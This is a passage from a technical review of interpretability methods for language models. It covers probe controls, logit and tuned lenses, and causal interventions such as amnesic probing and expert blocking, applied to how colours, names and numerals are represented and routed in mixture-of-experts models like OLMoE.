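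Researchers can deal with an expert's missing activations in several ways, but each changes what they measure. They could run every expert on every token, as Lo and colleagues did for one short phrase in Grok-1, but most of the resulting activations would never occur when the model runs normally. If they instead recorded zeros wherever the router did not choose the expert, a probe could succeed just by detecting whether the expert was active, and it would then measure routing. They could also compare two experts only on tokens that both received, which is fairer but leaves out the tokens that most distinguish them.

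The gaps also affect counts of neurons. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, two tokens that share no chosen experts also share none of the 4,096 neurons per layer that inneratom-ai mentions. So unlike a dense model, this model has no single list of activations to compare across tokens.

### Length and outlying dimensions

Even with complete data, a difference in accuracy between two layers may have little to do with the category. One reason is that a hidden state is a sum of updates, so its length tends to increase from layer to layer. If each update had length 1 and was perpendicular to the rest, the sum would have length 2 after four updates and 4 after sixteen.

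The penalty λ‖wₗ‖² makes a probe's fit depend on the length of the hidden states. If a later layer only doubled the length of every hidden state, weights half as large would give the same probabilities, and the penalty would fall to a quarter. The probe at that layer could then fit its training data more closely, even though the category would be no easier to separate. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used the same penalty setting at every layer. Researchers can avoid the problem by rescaling the hidden states at each layer or by choosing λ for each layer using a separate set of tokens.

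Activations can also be far larger in a few dimensions than in the rest. Li and Subramani found activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In the middle layers of the Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia models, very few directions accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation between hidden states. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally concludes that individual coordinates stand out because of Adam, a common optimiser that scales its adjustments separately for each parameter.

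Dimensions with large values distort measures of similarity more than they distort probes. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first coordinate their similarity is 0. A linear probe can ignore the first coordinate and separate them using the other two. Li and Subramani's probes stayed accurate in the layers where a few directions dominated, so a sudden change in cosine similarity at some depth doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed how it represents a category.

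### Reading hidden states with the model's own output matrix

A sweep fits new probe weights at every layer, so its accuracy curve can also hide a change in the direction that separates two categories. If the first coordinate separated colours from numerals at layer 5 and the second did so at layer 20, both probes could score 100 per cent.

One way to look for such changes is to read every layer with the same fixed rule. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W to an intermediate hidden state:

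logit lens(hₗ) = normalise(hₗ) W

This amounts to skipping all the remaining layers. In the four-expert layer from the first section, which is the last in its model and has no normalisation, the hidden state of "blue" is (2, 0, 1) before the experts run. The lens gives "sky" a logit of 2 and "days" a logit of 0, so "sky" has a probability of 88 per cent. After the experts add their update, that probability rises to 94 per cent.

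The logit lens shows which tokens a hidden state predicts, so at "blue" it may return "sky" without showing whether the hidden state marks "blue" as a colour. It can also miss information that a probe finds. When comparing "is" with "are", for example, the lens uses only the direction in which their unembedding vectors differ, while a probe can use any direction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could recover whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before this information appeared in the model's own output or in the output produced with the unembedding from any other stage of training.

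Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. They proposed a tuned lens, which first adjusts the hidden state with a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ fitted for each layer:

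tuned lens(hₗ) = logit lens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The tuned lens has parameters Aₗ and bₗ for each layer, trained to make its output match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This training requires no labeled tokens. The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens at every depth.

### Do directions keep their meaning between layers?

Belrose and colleagues argue that the tuned lens is needed because features may be represented differently at different layers. To support this, they compared how hidden states vary at each layer of Pythia 12B. After they removed two outlying dimensions that appeared at layer 4, the patterns of variation differed more the farther apart two layers were. This change was gradual enough that a tuned lens fitted at one layer usually worked at nearby layers with modest loss.

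In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), work from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

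The J-lens was used to interpret these outputs. Elie describes the underlying measurement in *J-space, open models*. The researcher nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final hidden state moves, and averages the response over many texts to get a matrix Jₗ. Multiplying a direction by Jₗ and then by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens that direction makes more likely. Unlike the logit lens, this includes the average effect of the later layers, but the result depends on the texts used.

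The two findings can both be true. Belrose and colleagues measured which directions vary most, and these can change across layers even if every direction keeps its meaning. Suppose one direction always stands for "this token is a colour" and another for "the next token is a noun". If the first varies most in early layers and the second in late ones, the measurement will show a change between layers.

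The tuned lens's success does not settle the question either, because its matrix Aₗ could improve predictions in two ways. It can correct for a change of direction, and it can also add in advance what later layers usually add. For example, if later layers nearly always raise the score of "days" after "seven", Aₗ can raise it early.

The neuron result is also limited because attention and the embedding write to the residual stream too, and their contributions might shift where neurons' outputs do not. The architecture also accounts for some of the stability. A vector added at layer 10 and the same vector added at layer 20 both reach the same unembedding matrix through the residual stream, so part of their effect on the output will be alike whatever the layers in between do.

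A researcher could test whether colours, names and numerals are represented along the same directions across layers by fitting a probe at one layer and applying it unchanged at the others. If a colour probe from layer 5 still works at layer 20, the direction it uses is still associated with colour there. If it fails but a new probe fitted at layer 20 succeeds, the colour information may have moved to another direction, or other information may now overlap with the old direction.

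## Which controls show that a probing or routing result is not an artefact?

A probe can score well because it has memorised words or learned the task by itself, and an expert can look specialised only because researchers searched thousands to find it. Each problem needs its own control, and the most useful ones test a probe on words absent from its training data, measure what a layer adds to the embedding, and check whether random lists of words produce experts that look equally specialised.

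### When the probe learns the task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. For each distinct word, they drew a part of speech at random and used it for every occurrence, so "river" might always count as a conjunction. Hidden states can't contain these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. The gap between its two scores is its selectivity:

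selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

They ran the test on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers above its word embeddings. They tried both linear probes and small neural networks with a hidden layer, which can also learn nonlinear rules.

| Probe | Hidden states | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
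| Network, 1,000 hidden units | First layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | First layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real labels and by 21.6 on the random ones. Its slightly higher score on the real labels is therefore not evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech nonlinearly.

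Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gives higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer and use word identity as a shortcut. An untrained layer, with random weights on top of ELMo's trained embeddings, comes within 0.3 points of the second layer's accuracy, so accuracy alone would suggest that training the second layer added almost nothing.

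Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the ideal solution to the random-label task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, and questions whether such accuracy comes from the probe alone. The score depends on the layer as well as the probe, because a probe can look up a word's label only if the layer's hidden state identifies the word.

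### How many labels the probe needs

Instead of restricting the probe, a researcher can measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total length in bits is

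L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, in blocks of 10, 90 and 900. The first block always takes 10 bits to encode. If colour words differ from other words in one simple way, a probe trained on the first 10 labels might give each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.9, and one trained on the first 100 might give each correct label in the third block 0.98, for a total of about 50 bits. If the probe has to memorise words, those probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.8, for a total of about 390 bits. The probe could reach the same accuracy in both cases after training on all 1,000 labels.

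With ELMo's embeddings, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3 per cent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 per cent), but the random labels took 302,000 bits to transmit and the real ones 173,000. This description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.48 against 97.31 per cent), and with another it was less accurate (97.38 against 97.48). With both seeds, the description length was about 96,000 bits for the first layer and 115,000 for the second.

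### A probe that may have done the arithmetic

Nonlinear probes can compute an answer from the information in a hidden state, even if the model has not computed it. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports a likely case in small four-layer models that add three-digit numbers. One of these models read each number as a single token and wrote the sum one digit at a time, starting with the units, so at the equals sign it needed only the units digit of the answer.

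Linear probes at the equals sign recovered the units digit but stayed near chance for the tens and hundreds. A probe with 64 hidden units did better than chance on the tens and hundreds at the two middle layers, but not at the last. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that this probe was partly solving the addition itself.

They interpret a similar gap differently in another of their models, which wrote the whole sum as one token. A nonlinear probe again recovered a digit much better than a linear one, and they suggest that the model may represent the digit nonlinearly. This is plausible because that model needed the digit for its answer, but probe scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A researcher could train the same nonlinear probe on the embeddings of the two numbers being added. If it recovered the tens digit equally well from those, its success on the hidden states would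 not show that the model had done the addition.

The same problem can arise with names. If attention has copied "Mr" into the hidden state of "Brown", a nonlinear probe could combine the two to classify "Brown" as a surname.

### Testing on new words

When researchers split a colour probe's data by sentence, a word such as "blue" usually appears in both the training and the test set, and the probe can succeed by memorising that word's label. They can prevent this by holding out whole words, so that no test word appears in training. Suppose a researcher randomly gives each of 80 words one of two labels and collects 100 sentences for each word. With a split by sentence, a probe that memorises all 80 labels scores 100 per cent. If 16 of the words occur only in the test set, the probe's expected score on them is 50 per cent. A colour probe that scores 95 per cent on 16 new words must have found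 something that they share with the training words.

Related forms such as "blue", "Blue" and "bluish" should stay on the same side of the split, because their embeddings are probably similar.

Holding out words also shows how little data some studies have. An accuracy of 90 per cent on 2,000 test tokens seems to have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. But if the tokens come from 20 words, and the probe gets each word either always right or always wrong, the standard error is

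√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 points. More sentences about the same 20 words would not reduce it.

### Can a later layer add information?

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to comparing layers. They treat a probe's score as an estimate of mutual information, here between a label T and the hidden states H(S) that a model computes from a text S. Processing a text cannot add information about it. If every text also produces different hidden states, it is possible in principle to recover the text from them, so nothing is lost either:

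I(T; S) ≥ I(T; H(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

All three quantities must therefore be equal. With a perfect probe, the accuracy curve for a decoder-only model could rise only once, when the first attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and would then stay flat.

Later work supports the assumption that different texts produce different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states in a standard decoder-only transformer. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same final hidden state. Their proof requires every component to be a smooth function, so it does not directly cover mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny change in the router's scores can switch a token to another expert.

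Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. When they compared BERT with fastText's fixed word vectors, BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always less than 9 per cent of the total. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative. In theory it can't be negative, so even their best probes missed some of the information.

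Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but only the decrypted one is of practical use to someone without the key. They therefore build on a measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which limits the reader to a chosen family V of functions, such as linear probes:

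I(V) = H(V)(T) − H(V)(T | R)

Here H(V)(T | R) is the lowest average of −log₂ f(T | R) that any function f in the family can achieve when given the representation R, and H(V)(T) is the same quantity when f is not given R.

For example, suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a token is a name exactly when they match. The hidden state determines the label, so it contains 1 bit of information about it. But by this measure, a linear probe does best by giving every token a probability of 0.5, so the linearly usable information is 0. If the next layer writes the product of the two coordinates into a third, a linear probe can read the label directly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the total stays the same.

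Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease. The disagreement is therefore partly about what probing is for. For locating token categories, usable information is the better choice because the model's own components can't perform unlimited computation on a hidden state. A router, for instance, applies a single matrix. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar distinction, since hidden states can uniquely determine the input text even when the text is hard to compute from them.

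### What a layer adds to the embedding

The simplest way to control for the embedding is to subtract its score from the layer's. In the invented sweep from the previous section, layer 8 scored 14.2 points higher than the embedding for names but 0.1 points lower for numerals.

Subtracting the embedding probe's accuracy from a later layer's can hide what the later layer contributes if that layer has also lost information. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test tokens are unambiguous and 100 are ambiguous words like "Brown". A probe on the embedding gets all 900 unambiguous tokens right and half of the ambiguous ones by guessing, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. A probe on a later layer gets 95 of the ambiguous tokens right, but only 850 of the unambiguous ones, because individual words have become harder to identify. Its accuracy is 94.5 per cent, so the layer appears to add nothing.

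Conditional probing, the method Hewitt and colleagues propose, gives the probe both vectors at once:

gain = score(embedding and layer) − score(embedding)

In the example, the combined probe could reach 99.5 per cent, a gain of 4.5 points. This gain reflects the layer's contribution to resolving the ambiguous words, and is not reduced by what the embedding already supplies.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to RoBERTa, an encoder with 12 layers. With simple subtraction, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information not available from the embedding lasted much deeper, and that only the rest decayed. For named entities, a category that includes personal names, the two methods gave the same trend across layers. Subtraction may therefore be adequate for names, although this may not hold for decoder-only models, which,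 unlike RoBERTa, can't use the words after a name.

### Properties that accompany a category

A probe can pass all these tests by detecting a property that is only correlated with the category, such as capitalisation. Suppose 98 per cent of names in a sample begin with a capital, compared with 10 per cent of other words. In a balanced test, the rule "capitalised words are names" is right 94 per cent of the time. The rule cannot predict random labels, so its selectivity is high, and it works just as well on new names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

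Researchers can prevent this by matching the comparison words to the category words. If every capitalised name is paired with a capitalised word from another category, such as "Monday" or "Toyota", the accuracy of a rule based on capitalisation falls to 50 per cent. The two sets should also match in word frequency and number of tokens per word. Researchers should compare colour words with other adjectives, such as "wooden" and "cheap", or the probe may only detect that a word is an adjective.

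A probe can also score well by detecting position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Success was more common at earlier positions, so the paper used two controls for position. One gave all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any link between labels and individual states. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1, their average advantage was 0.284 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 in a Qwen model with 7 billion. In a study of names, shuffling labels only among capitalised words would similarly show how much of a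 probe's performance goes beyond detecting capitals.

Ambiguous words provide a stricter test because the token is the same in both classes. If "Brown" and "May" each appear equally often as surnames and in other uses, a probe on the token embedding can't exceed 50 per cent accuracy. In a decoder-only model, the clue has to come before the word, as in "Mr Brown" and "painted in Dark Brown". But a clue like "Mr" may be enough to identify the class by itself. A probe trained on the embeddings of the word and the one before it shows how accurate a probe on the hidden state could be if that state only held copies of both.

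### Searching thousands of experts

If a test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate, one expert in 20 will seem to specialise in a category that has no effect on routing. The table shows how many such experts to expect.

| | Experts | Chance specialists, one category | Chance specialists, three categories | Corrected threshold, three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MoE-L encoder | 192 | 10 | 29 | 0.00009 |
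| OLMoE | 1,024 | 51 | 154 | 0.00002 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (48 layers of 128) | 6,144 | 307 | 922 | 0.000003 |

Zoph and colleagues picked their examples by eye, so their false-positive rate is unknown. But the first row shows how easily a search through 192 experts can produce a few convincing lists.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights, testing many combinations of layer and direction for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some combinations pass the 5 per cent significance threshold.

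The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, as in the table's last column. It makes even one false positive unlikely, but it can miss weak specialists. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p(k) ≤ 0.05 k / m

and accepts the first k results. If 400 experts pass, about 20 of them at most should be false positives on average.

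Neither correction helps if the original test treats every token as independent. Suppose an expert receives 12.5 per cent of all tokens and 13.5 per cent of 10,000 numerals. The difference is three standard errors, which looks significant. But if "one" makes up a fifth of those numerals and goes to this expert 17.5 per cent of the time, that word explains the whole difference.

A better test shuffles labels between words. To test 40 numerals, a researcher draws 999 random lists of 40 words with similar frequencies and finds the highest lift that each list achieves at any expert. If fewer than 50 lists equal or exceed the highest lift for the real numerals, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. This allows for the size of the search, because the random lists are also scored at their best expert. It also needs far fewer shuffles than testing each expert separately. *The Dead Salmons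 of AI Interpretability* notes that the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). Separate tests in OLMoE would therefore need over 61,000 shuffles to reach the corrected threshold for three categories.

### Random routers and repeated training

Even when a difference in routing is real, the router may not have learned it. Numerals have similar hidden states, so almost any linear router will tend to send them to the same experts. In Gopinath and colleagues' small bilingual model, a router left at its random starting values produced about a quarter of the trained router's mutual information at layer 5. Such a router is a better baseline for measuring what the trained router learned than random routing, which gives mutual information close to zero.

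In a model someone else trained, a researcher can replace the router's matrix with a random one and recalculate which experts it would choose from the same hidden states. The random router must also give each expert its usual share of tokens. Otherwise, the part that all hidden states have in common could send nearly everything to the same few experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) trains small models on clearly separate kinds of text, with a reference router that assigns experts by kind of text. This router outperformed every learned router tested, so it provides an upper limit for comparison, while the random router provides a lower one.

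Retraining the model from a different random starting point shows whether a pattern comes from the model's design or from a single run. Expert 7 in one run has no counterpart in the next, so researchers have to compare whole layers. If the peak fell at random on one of four sparse layers, two runs would agree a quarter of the time, which is too often for two runs to be enough. Five runs would all agree only once in 256 times.

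### A study of colours, names and numerals in OLMoE

OLMoE is a practical choice for such a study. It has 16 layers of 64 experts, its developers have released its parameters, training data and code, and earlier word counts and expert labels are available for comparison. The study could use 40 words per category, each with a comparison word matched for frequency, capitalisation and number of tokens, and 250 occurrences of every word. That gives 10,000 tokens per category, and an average expert would receive 1,250 of them.

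| | Category words | Comparison words | Ambiguous words, with the clue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | "blue", "beige" | "tall", "wooden" | "painted it rose", "she picked a rose" |
| Names | "Kevin", "Martha" | "Monday", "Toyota" | "Mr Brown", "painted in Dark Brown" |
| Numerals | "seven", "47" | "several", "kg" | "page one", "the blue one" |

For words with several tokens, the study would use the last token. It would leave out the first token of each text, which Li and colleagues found to have unusual router scores.

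At each layer, the researcher trains a linear probe on the router's input, holding out eight category words and their comparison words in each of five rounds. The main result is the conditional gain over the embedding, and description length serves as a check on how easily the probe learns. For numerals, the researcher also trains a probe on number words and tests it on digits, which share no spelling with them. The ambiguous words are tested separately, against a baseline probe trained on the embeddings of the current and preceding tokens.

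For routing, the researcher uses half the words in each category to find the experts with the highest lift and the other half to measure that lift. An expert that receives "blue" and "red" counts as specialised in colours only if it also receives "green" and "beige". The researcher repeats both steps with the 999 random word lists and uses 20 random routers to set the lower limit. An expert that passes may still not be exclusive to colours, since Lasy and colleagues found that OLMoE's experts typically respond to many unrelated things. The study should therefore report what share of the expert's tokens are colour words.

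OLMoE comes from one training run, and repeating it would be very expensive. Training five much smaller models of the same design would at least show whether the depth profile recurs with different random starts. To estimate uncertainty within OLMoE, the researcher would repeatedly resample the words, not the tokens, and recalculate the difference between layers each time. Sixteen layers make 120 pairs, and at a 5 per cent error rate about six would seem to differ by chance. The researcher should therefore choose a few comparisons before seeing the results, such as the embedding against the first layer and the first layer against the eighth.

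## Does the model use category information at the layer where it is found?

A model does not necessarily use category information at the layer where it is found. In BERT, probes could identify parts of speech at every layer, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. In mixture-of-experts models, blocking or promoting particular experts can change predictions about colours, names and numbers. But most of these experiments lack a fair control, and no published study appears to have tested a token category this way at every layer.

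Researchers have four main ways of intervening in a model to test whether it uses a piece of information.

| Intervention | If the prediction changes | If it does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a decodable direction | The model relied on that direction, or on something correlated with it | The model doesn't need the direction there, or later layers can rebuild the information |
| Swapping activations between inputs | The swapped state carries a difference that affects the output, which may or may not be the category | The difference has no effect there, or it also reaches the output by another route |
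| Blocking an expert | The expert contributed to this prediction | The router had not selected the expert, its output was small, or other components made up for it |
| Steering the router | The favoured experts can shift the prediction | Those experts don't write the category, or later layers override them |

Steering, unlike the other three, shows what an expert can do when the router is made to favour it. The model may never use the expert that way without steering.

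### Removing a decodable direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing whatever a probe uses and checking whether the model still performs its task. If a linear probe has the weight vector w, the following projection removes its direction from a hidden state h:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

In the four-expert layer from the first section, the colour probe had w = (1, −1, 0). The hidden state of "blue" after the experts is (2.73, 0, 1.27), and removing its component along w gives (1.365, 1.365, 1.27). "Seven" is projected to the same point, so the probe can no longer separate the two words. The probability of "sky" after "blue" falls from 94 to 50 per cent, which shows that this toy model uses the direction.

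In a real model, one projection rarely removes all the category information, because a new probe can often find the category along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions, since any large change to the hidden states might harm the model.

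The tests used BERT, an encoder trained to fill in hidden words. In the results below, the input words were visible and the model only had to reproduce them.

| Information removed from the last layer | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (most common label) | Words correct before | Words correct after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
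| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases quite well, but the model reproduced words just as accurately after that information was removed. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the information about a property harmed the model's performance.

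Removing all part-of-speech information had a modest effect on BERT's predictions of hidden numerals. Its accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.4 per cent, compared with a fall from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent for determiners such as "the". A grammatical label narrows the choice to a handful of determiners but leaves a great many possible numbers.

Even these effects may be overestimated, because the repeated projections remove much more than the category. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated part of the study in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). The original method needed 765 projections to remove a set of 45 finer grammatical labels, and BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions. Removing the same number of random directions did more damage than removing the labels.

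Two more precise methods are mean projection, which removes one direction per class, running from the average of all other tokens to the average of the class, and LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about the label. With the 12 parts of speech, the original method lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 73.0 per cent, but mean projection lowered it only to 86.9 and LEACE to 90.2. Random removal of the same size lowered it by less than half a point. BERT therefore uses part of speech, but less than the first results suggested. Accuracy on numerals didn't fall with any of the three methods, but the published percentages are all multiples of one-ninth, so the test may have contained as few as nine numerals.

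### The layer that matters depends on the task

Elazar and colleagues also removed information from one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. With the words visible, a probe could identify part of speech with more than 80 per cent accuracy at every layer. Removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, where the model's accuracy was 41 points lower than with random removal. Removing named-entity information also did the most damage at layer 11, with a loss of 31 points.

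The pattern was different when the words were hidden from BERT. Part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the model. Named entities mattered most at layer 4, compared with layer 11 when the words were visible.

Removing a category at an early layer can also look harmless because later layers can restore it. When the researchers removed part of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes at later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The projection removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers could rebuild the category from the remaining information or from neighbouring words. These layer-by-layer results all come from the older removal method, and nobody seems to have repeated them with the more precise methods.

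### Swapping activations, and how much to change

A researcher can also run the model on two inputs and copy all or part of a hidden state from the first run into the second. The copied values come from a real run of the model, whereas deleting information with a projection can create hidden states that never occur naturally.

A swap also carries over everything else that differs between the inputs. If a researcher replaces the state at "blue" with the state at "seven", the prediction may change because of the word itself, its spelling or its frequency rather than its category. Using the same ambiguous word in both inputs avoids most of this problem. For example, a researcher could copy the state at "Brown" from "Mr Brown" into "Dark Brown" and check whether the model continues as if it had read a surname.

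Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put deletion and swapping on one scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is a on one input and a′ on a matched input of the opposite class. With m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a, setting the activation to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The unmodified model has a dose of +1, the midpoint between the two classes has 0, and a full swap has −1. If a neuron's activation is 6 for colour words and 2 for matched non-colour words, then m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting the neuron to zero, a common way to delete it, gives a dose of −2. This is well past the value for non-colour words, so the resulting damage would exaggerate how much the model normally relies on the neuron.

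### Why other components seem to compensate

Blocking a component can also do less damage than its normal contribution would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer increased another's effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation across model sizes and families, though it was usually incomplete.

It may seem odd that a model should have backups for damage that never occurs in normal use. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it doesn't. They studied how four dense models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the effect. They then varied the dose on those neurons and measured the contribution E of 81 later directions, mostly individual neurons. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping line:

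E(λ) = own + γλ

Of the 68, 52 had a negative γ, so they already opposed the main neurons in the undamaged model. This opposition weakened when the researchers weakened the main signal.

Suppose an expert adds 5 to the logit of a colour word and a later neuron subtracts 2 in response, for a net effect of 3. If a researcher blocks the expert, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 3. This makes the neuron look like a backup that switched on, although it only stopped opposing the expert. The proportion of opposing neurons may be unusual, because the researchers selected directions that were linked to words about truth and falsity.

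Mixture-of-experts models can also compensate through routing. If a researcher blocks an expert before the router selects experts, the one with the next-highest score takes its place, and the changed output can alter routing in every later layer. If the replacement does something similar to the blocked expert, the prediction will hardly change.

### Blocking experts that help to recall colours and birthplaces

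Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, come closest to testing colours and names. They asked models for facts such as the colour of the inside of a fruit, or the birthplace that a personal name suggests. For each kind of fact, they scored every neuron by how much it raised the log probability of the right answer x:

importance = log p(x | u + gv) − log p(x | u)

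Here u is the hidden state before the experts, v is what the neuron adds, and g is the router's weight for the neuron's expert. They ranked experts by how many of the 100 most important neurons each contained, then blocked the top-ranked experts.

The table shows the mean reciprocal rank before and after blocking ten experts. An answer scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

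| Fact | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| Birthplace from a name | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Capital of a country | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| First letter of a word | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.99 |

In OLMoE, the five leading experts for fruit colours were all in layers 12 to 15, the last quarter of the model. The task was to predict a colour from text about a fruit, which is different from processing the word "blue" in a sentence, so the result doesn't show that OLMoE represents colour words in those layers. The importance score also favours late layers because, like direct logit attribution, it leaves out effects through later layers. Two of the five experts were also among the top five for naming the general class of an object, so these weren't dedicated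 colour experts.

Like the study of standing committees, this one lacks a systematic comparison with other experts that the model uses as often, so blocking any ten of those might have caused similar losses. Blocking ten experts also raised some scores, including Mixtral's score for the typical age of people in an occupation, which went from 0.35 to 0.58.

The abstract contrasts a 43 per cent fall in Qwen1.5-MoE with a "76% drop" in OLMoE and concludes that depth and shared experts make a model more robust. These numbers match only the results for capitals, where OLMoE's score fell *to* 0.76, a loss of 24 per cent, so Qwen1.5-MoE lost more. OLMoE lost more on the other three facts in the table.

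Mixtral usually lost the least, even though ten experts are 4 per cent of all its experts and only about 1 per cent of OLMoE's. The researchers suggest that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one dense network, in which case a replacement expert could do much the same work as the original.

Another experiment tested whether attention guides the routers. In Qwen1.5-MoE, suppressing a single attention head in layer 19 cut the average router probability of the top four experts by 54 per cent and the score by 29 per cent. Forcing the model to use expert 59 in layer 20 restored about half of the lost score, bringing it to 85 per cent of its original value. This is better evidence than blocking alone because restoring one particular expert partly reversed a specific fault.

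### Experts that are busy and experts that matter

A routing table shows which experts receive a category, but Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Gets Activated* that those experts need not determine the output. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on three kinds of text: television dialogue labelled for emotion, general exam questions and school mathematics. They call an expert a "domain expert" if the router chooses it often and confidently for one kind of text. To find "driver experts", they perturbed the router's scores and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

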